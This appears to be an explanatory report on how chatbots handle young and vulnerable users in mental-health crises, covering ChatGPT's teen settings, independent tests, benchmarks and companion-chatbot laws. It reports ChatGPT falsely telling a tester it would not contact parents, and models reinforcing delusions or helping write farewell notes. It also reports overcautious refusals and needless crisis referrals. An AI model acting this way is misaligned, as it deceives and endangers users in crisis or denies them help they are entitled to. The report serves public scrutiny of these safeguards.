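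Estimating users' ages reduces everyone's privacy, because the system has to analyse what people write and when. If it wrongly classed 1% of a billion adults as teenagers, ten million people would have to choose between proving their identity and accepting a teenager's settings. Someone using a chatbot because they are ashamed of a problem may not want to do either.

### What the teen settings change

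On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 also prohibit first-person sexual or violent role-play and bar the model from implying that it has feelings.

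Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. ChatGPT refused testers' requests for romantic and sexual role-play, and it generally withheld instructions for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. But when a tester wrote as though already in a relationship with ChatGPT, without asking for role-play, it answered as the partner. It also declined one violent role-play but began acting out the scene in the next sentence. These failures suggest that the safeguards detect explicit requests for prohibited content more reliably than they detect such content when it arises in a conversation.

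Replies to mental health prompts became about half as long, but their average reading level rose from roughly eighth to tenth grade, which is difficult for many 13-year-olds. The testers found no meaningful difference between the replies to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so 17-year-olds may face restrictions designed for younger children.

### Alerts to parents

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's systems flag a high-risk conversation, OpenAI aims to alert the parent by email, text message or push notification within an hour. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm and violence, and have covered eating disorders since September 2026. Teenagers without a linked parent do not get this protection, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls fail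 most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen linked accounts with no chat history and divided them among four fictional teenagers in crisis. Writing as these teenagers, they explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, but no alerts arrived.

Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch each arrived within an hour but did not show when the conversation took place. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is.

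OpenAI says that parent and teen accounts need about three hours to finish linking, and argues in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of Common Sense Media's testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

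The objection weakens the claim about account history, because the accounts that produced alerts had long histories but testers had also linked them long before. The alerts after the launch also went to a paid account, while all the new accounts were free. A better test would use the same type of account throughout and wait a day after linking before the first disclosure. But the delay cannot explain the lack of alerts for accounts linked for more than three hours. A parent who links an account one evening out of worry needs to know that the alerts will not work at first. OpenAI added this to its help page only after the dispute.

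Alerts can also cause harm when they are correct. One fictional teenager created by the testers lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert might have put her in danger. In another conversation, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact their parents, although alerts were switched on. A teenager who discovers that such an assurance was false may stop confiding in anyone.

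### Noticing a crisis and reaching a person

Many crises become clear only over several messages. Common Sense Media (2025) reviewed several chatbots and criticised them for failing to connect symptoms that together indicated a crisis. OpenAI is addressing this problem by training ChatGPT to take account of earlier warning signs.

Remembering those signs conflicts with privacy. In the 2026 test, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. People should normally be able to delete what a company stores about their health. But someone who is becoming paranoid has an obvious reason to ask for this, and deletion disables any safeguard that relies on those memories.

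Even when the model detects a crisis, other parts of the app may not respond to it. Deep into a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT showed a tester two replies and a prompt to pick the one they preferred, as part of a product experiment. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an app-store rating.

A trusted contact is a friend or relative whom an adult chooses in advance for the company to alert. This respects the user's choice far more than alerting a parent does, and the user can leave out anyone dangerous to them. But an alert still discloses something very private, possibly because of a false alarm, and the arrangement protects only people who name someone while they are well. Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, so she might not have named anybody.

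In human review, a person reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes simulated crises in Sonar and Alongside, two apps that schools provide. In both, a person called the test account's guardian and notified the school. Review takes staff time, and it means a stranger reads what the teenager wrote. It is easier for a school, which knows who the pupil is and whom to phone, than for a company that may have only an email address. Because crises are rare in general use, most of the flagged conversations would be false alarms.

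### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

Common Sense Media also tested whether ChatGPT directs teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists picked 201 mental health prompts that called for a referral to a crisis or medical resource. Testers ran them on the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds before and after the launch. The table shows the share of replies with each feature.

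| Feature of the reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asks at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The report's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, comes from the 74% in the third row. The figure was 77% before the launch, a difference of about six prompts, so it is weak evidence that the teen settings made matters worse. Mentions of hotlines fell by more, and ChatGPT's questions disappeared, a change too large to be chance. Most of the earlier questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint right then, and the answers could have changed the advice.

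For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource both before and after, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Replies about eating disorders never named a hotline. But ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought did not need one. The system had therefore not simply become more or less cautious.

OpenAI says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. As Fried reports it, this claim does not contradict the test, because the increase could have come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or mentioning suicide. To contradict it, OpenAI would need to publish the share of disclosures that led to a referral.

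The comparison is also limited because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings might not be responsible for any difference in results. Common Sense Media did not measure how well its raters agreed. It receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, but this does not seem to have softened its verdict. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" because referrals fell below its 95% standard for three severe harms, even though its clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. The label may be too harsh even if the measurements are accurate.

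### Seventy-five simulated adolescent emergencies

ChatGPT may still be safer than what a teenager would use instead. Brewster and colleagues compared 10 general assistants with 15 companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character. In 2025, one researcher had three conversations with each chatbot, posing in turn as an adolescent with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance use problem. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot they were reading.

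| Rating | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The companions did worse than the general assistants even on empathy, which they advertise. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* quotes one chatbot suggesting to the user who had been assaulted that their own actions might have attracted attention. All ten general assistants had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

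The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treated the 75 conversations as independent, although each chatbot supplied three of them. The gaps are wide enough that the general conclusion probably holds. Brewster told Science News that the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians, which makes it hard to judge the chatbots' advice overall. The researchers also left out chatbots built for mental health and those with pornographic content. Many of the products have changed since.

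### Transluce's 157 simulated users

The largest independent evaluation of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis came out on 31 August 2026. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It had them talk to 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest were more exploratory.

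Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often connected users to human support. The newest models still reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, but this was down from 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported that an update reduced replies falling short of its own standards by 65% to 80%. Transluce's results make such improvements more believable and show that other companies have made them too.

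Most of the remaining problems arose when a user presented the crisis as a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested the story was about the user. They rarely gave practical help with preparing for death, but when they did, they often helped with farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study* reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply, so a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the note.

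Blocking all such writing would be a mistake, because novelists write about suicide, bereaved people write poems about it, and someone with terminal cancer may want help with letters to her children. Transluce itself describes creative writing as a grey area. When earlier messages give cause for concern, the better response is probably to ask who the writing is for, and to stop helping with the text if the answer suggests danger.

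Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through an API. In March, Cantor and colleagues found that the apps were safer for the riskiest suicide questions. The results are compatible because Cantor's team counted direct answers to single questions, while Transluce scored long conversations for many kinds of behaviour. Protections that block a dangerous answer to one question may do little to stop a false belief from building up over twenty messages.

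Simulation let Transluce repeat the same crisis with every model without putting anyone at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real use, which made the simulated users more realistic. However, many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages do not reflect ordinary use. Transluce could test older models only through an API, where they may have behaved differently from the apps people used at the time. Simulation also cannot measure whether a better reply prevents a death, because simulated users do not go on to act after the conversation.

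### What VERA-MH, K-Bench and MentalHealthBench measure

Companies and hospitals can run standard tests, called benchmarks, on their own systems. VERA-MH, the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues helped to validate, has become an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented users, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. It recommends two conversations with each user. One language model plays the user and another judges the transcript by answering up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, so testers can see which failure caused a bad mark.

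In an earlier version with ten user profiles, Bentley and colleagues found that clinicians agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77) and that the automated judge agreed well with their consensus (0.81). But the clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the invented users were and how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. The agreement scores therefore come from conversations that may not resemble real ones.

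VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. It scores each conversation separately and looks only at the model's words, so it cannot test whether the model remembers signs of danger from earlier conversations, or whether the app shows crisis banners or sends alerts. A parent could not tell from a good score whether the app will contact them.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) also covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. It tested 125 configurations of 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, too high to distinguish much between models. The average for exploring risk, such as asking about relevant circumstances and sources of support, was 79.9, with individual scores from 22.1 to 93.1. The weaker score for exploring risk is consistent with the loss of questions in ChatGPT for Teens. *AI Chatbots Often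 Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research with similar findings, in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users to help.

MentalHealthBench tests a wider range of conversations. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out everyday matters, such as stress, a difficult relationship or supporting somebody else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an AI-generated brief, gives its size as 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 scoring criteria. Including ordinary conversations is useful because a chatbot that treats everyone as a patient could still do well on a test limited to emergencies. Because OpenAI developed the test,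 a high score from one of its own models would mean more if an outside group had run it.

VERA-MH and MentalHealthBench are open, so others can check and correct them, but developers can also train models to pass them. Vowels and colleagues keep their test conversations secret to prevent this, so outsiders have to place more trust in the researchers. A hospital choosing a chatbot would benefit from using one open test and one secret test.

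### Whether vulnerable users should get stricter filters

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat all users as minors unless it has verified that they are adults, and to keep minors off ChatGPT until independent tests confirm that the safeguards work. Many people hold the milder view that anyone identified as vulnerable should get stricter filters. Both views are justified only if companies can identify vulnerable people, stricter filters help them, and the help justifies their loss of privacy and autonomy.

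Companies can identify some vulnerable users. A reliable identity check can establish someone's age, and current models recognise most explicit crises, though they are much worse at recognising a crisis that the user hides or presents as fiction. Models usually don't know a user's diagnosis, and if they guessed it from conversations, the user might never learn of the guess or be able to correct it. Treating every user as vulnerable until there is evidence to the contrary, as a supporter of strict filters might suggest, would identify more teenagers but require every adult to prove their age. It would not help an adult like Rottenberg, who would have passed the check.

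Whether stricter filters help depends on what they restrict. Withholding suicide methods, target weights and sexual role-play from a 13-year-old prevents serious harm with little downside. Refusing to discuss suicide at all can leave the same child feeling rejected, as some adults felt when chatbots refused them. After the teen settings launched, ChatGPT still withheld dangerous instructions, but it named hotlines less often and asked far fewer questions. A company can therefore tighten a product's restrictions without making it better at helping someone in danger.

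Strict rules on one product can also drive teenagers to another. If OpenAI excluded everyone under 18, some would presumably turn to companion chatbots, which gave a specific referral in only 11% of conversations in Brewster's study. Common Sense Media could reply that a parent who knows there is no protection will watch more closely than one who trusts a faulty alert. That is a good reason for OpenAI to describe the alerts more modestly, but a weaker reason to exclude teenagers, because nobody seems to have measured where they would go instead.

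The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because the loss varies so much between safeguards. Most people accept that a doctor may break confidentiality to save a life, but the doctor has examined the patient and answers to a professional body, whereas a classifier has only a transcript and makes many mistakes. An alert to a parent about imminent danger can be justified if a trained person has checked it first and can alert another adult instead when the parent is the threat. Routine reports on what a teenager discusses would be much harder to justify, especially if the teenager is asking about their sexuality and is not ready to tell their family.

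Restricting adults because of a diagnosis would be unfair to the many who are well. A woman with bipolar disorder has as much right as anyone to read about medication or write a dark novel. She could choose her own limits while she is well, such as a rule that the chatbot should contact her sister if she stops sleeping. This would respect her autonomy and avoid much of the difficulty of identifying vulnerable users. She may want to cancel the rule just when she needs it, so a delay of a day or two before cancellation takes effect would help.

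Some safeguards can protect vulnerable users without identifying them. A chatbot can refuse to confirm a delusion, or ask whether a person is safe after a worrying message, with almost no loss to other users. Companies should give these protections to everyone and reserve stricter filters for content that is harmless to most people but dangerous to a few.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

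California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. People injured by a violation can sue.

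New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users of any age that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

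In *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis*, Moen (2026) counts three states with laws on how chatbots respond to crises, two of which require a crisis protocol. Another new California law will require companies to switch off advertising-related data settings for teenagers, who should not be able to turn them back on, according to Common Sense Media. This addresses a gap, since testers found personalised advertising and marketing switched on by default when they created teen accounts.

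The evidence supports some of these duties better than others. In Brewster's study, companion chatbots rarely referred users to help, while general assistants did so in most conversations, so the referral duty is both needed and feasible. It is unknown how many users then call. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. California's annual count of referrals will not measure how many users call, and it could encourage needless referrals, such as those for ADHD.

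Support for the three-hour reminders is much weaker. None of the studies described here tested whether they reduce harm. Common Sense Media's testers disclosed a crisis within minutes, long before a reminder would appear. ChatGPT's break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. They never appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats. If other companies also time each chat separately, a teenager who keeps starting new ones may never see a reminder.

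The wording of the laws leaves other gaps. California's duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, and a court might have to decide whether OpenAI knows a user's age when the account lists it as 19 but ChatGPT acknowledges that the user is 13. Asking unprompted questions about emotions is part of New York's definition of a companion, so a cautious company might have its chatbot ask fewer questions, although current chatbots most need to ask questions about safety.

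Lawsuits may reveal more than the reports to regulators, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. These may show whether its filters flagged a conversation and what the company did next. OpenAI, Google and other companies face several suits over people who died by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot, and Florida has also sued OpenAI, according to Axios. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but other families have, claiming that chatbots led to or supported the suicides. Courts would have to decide those claims case by case.
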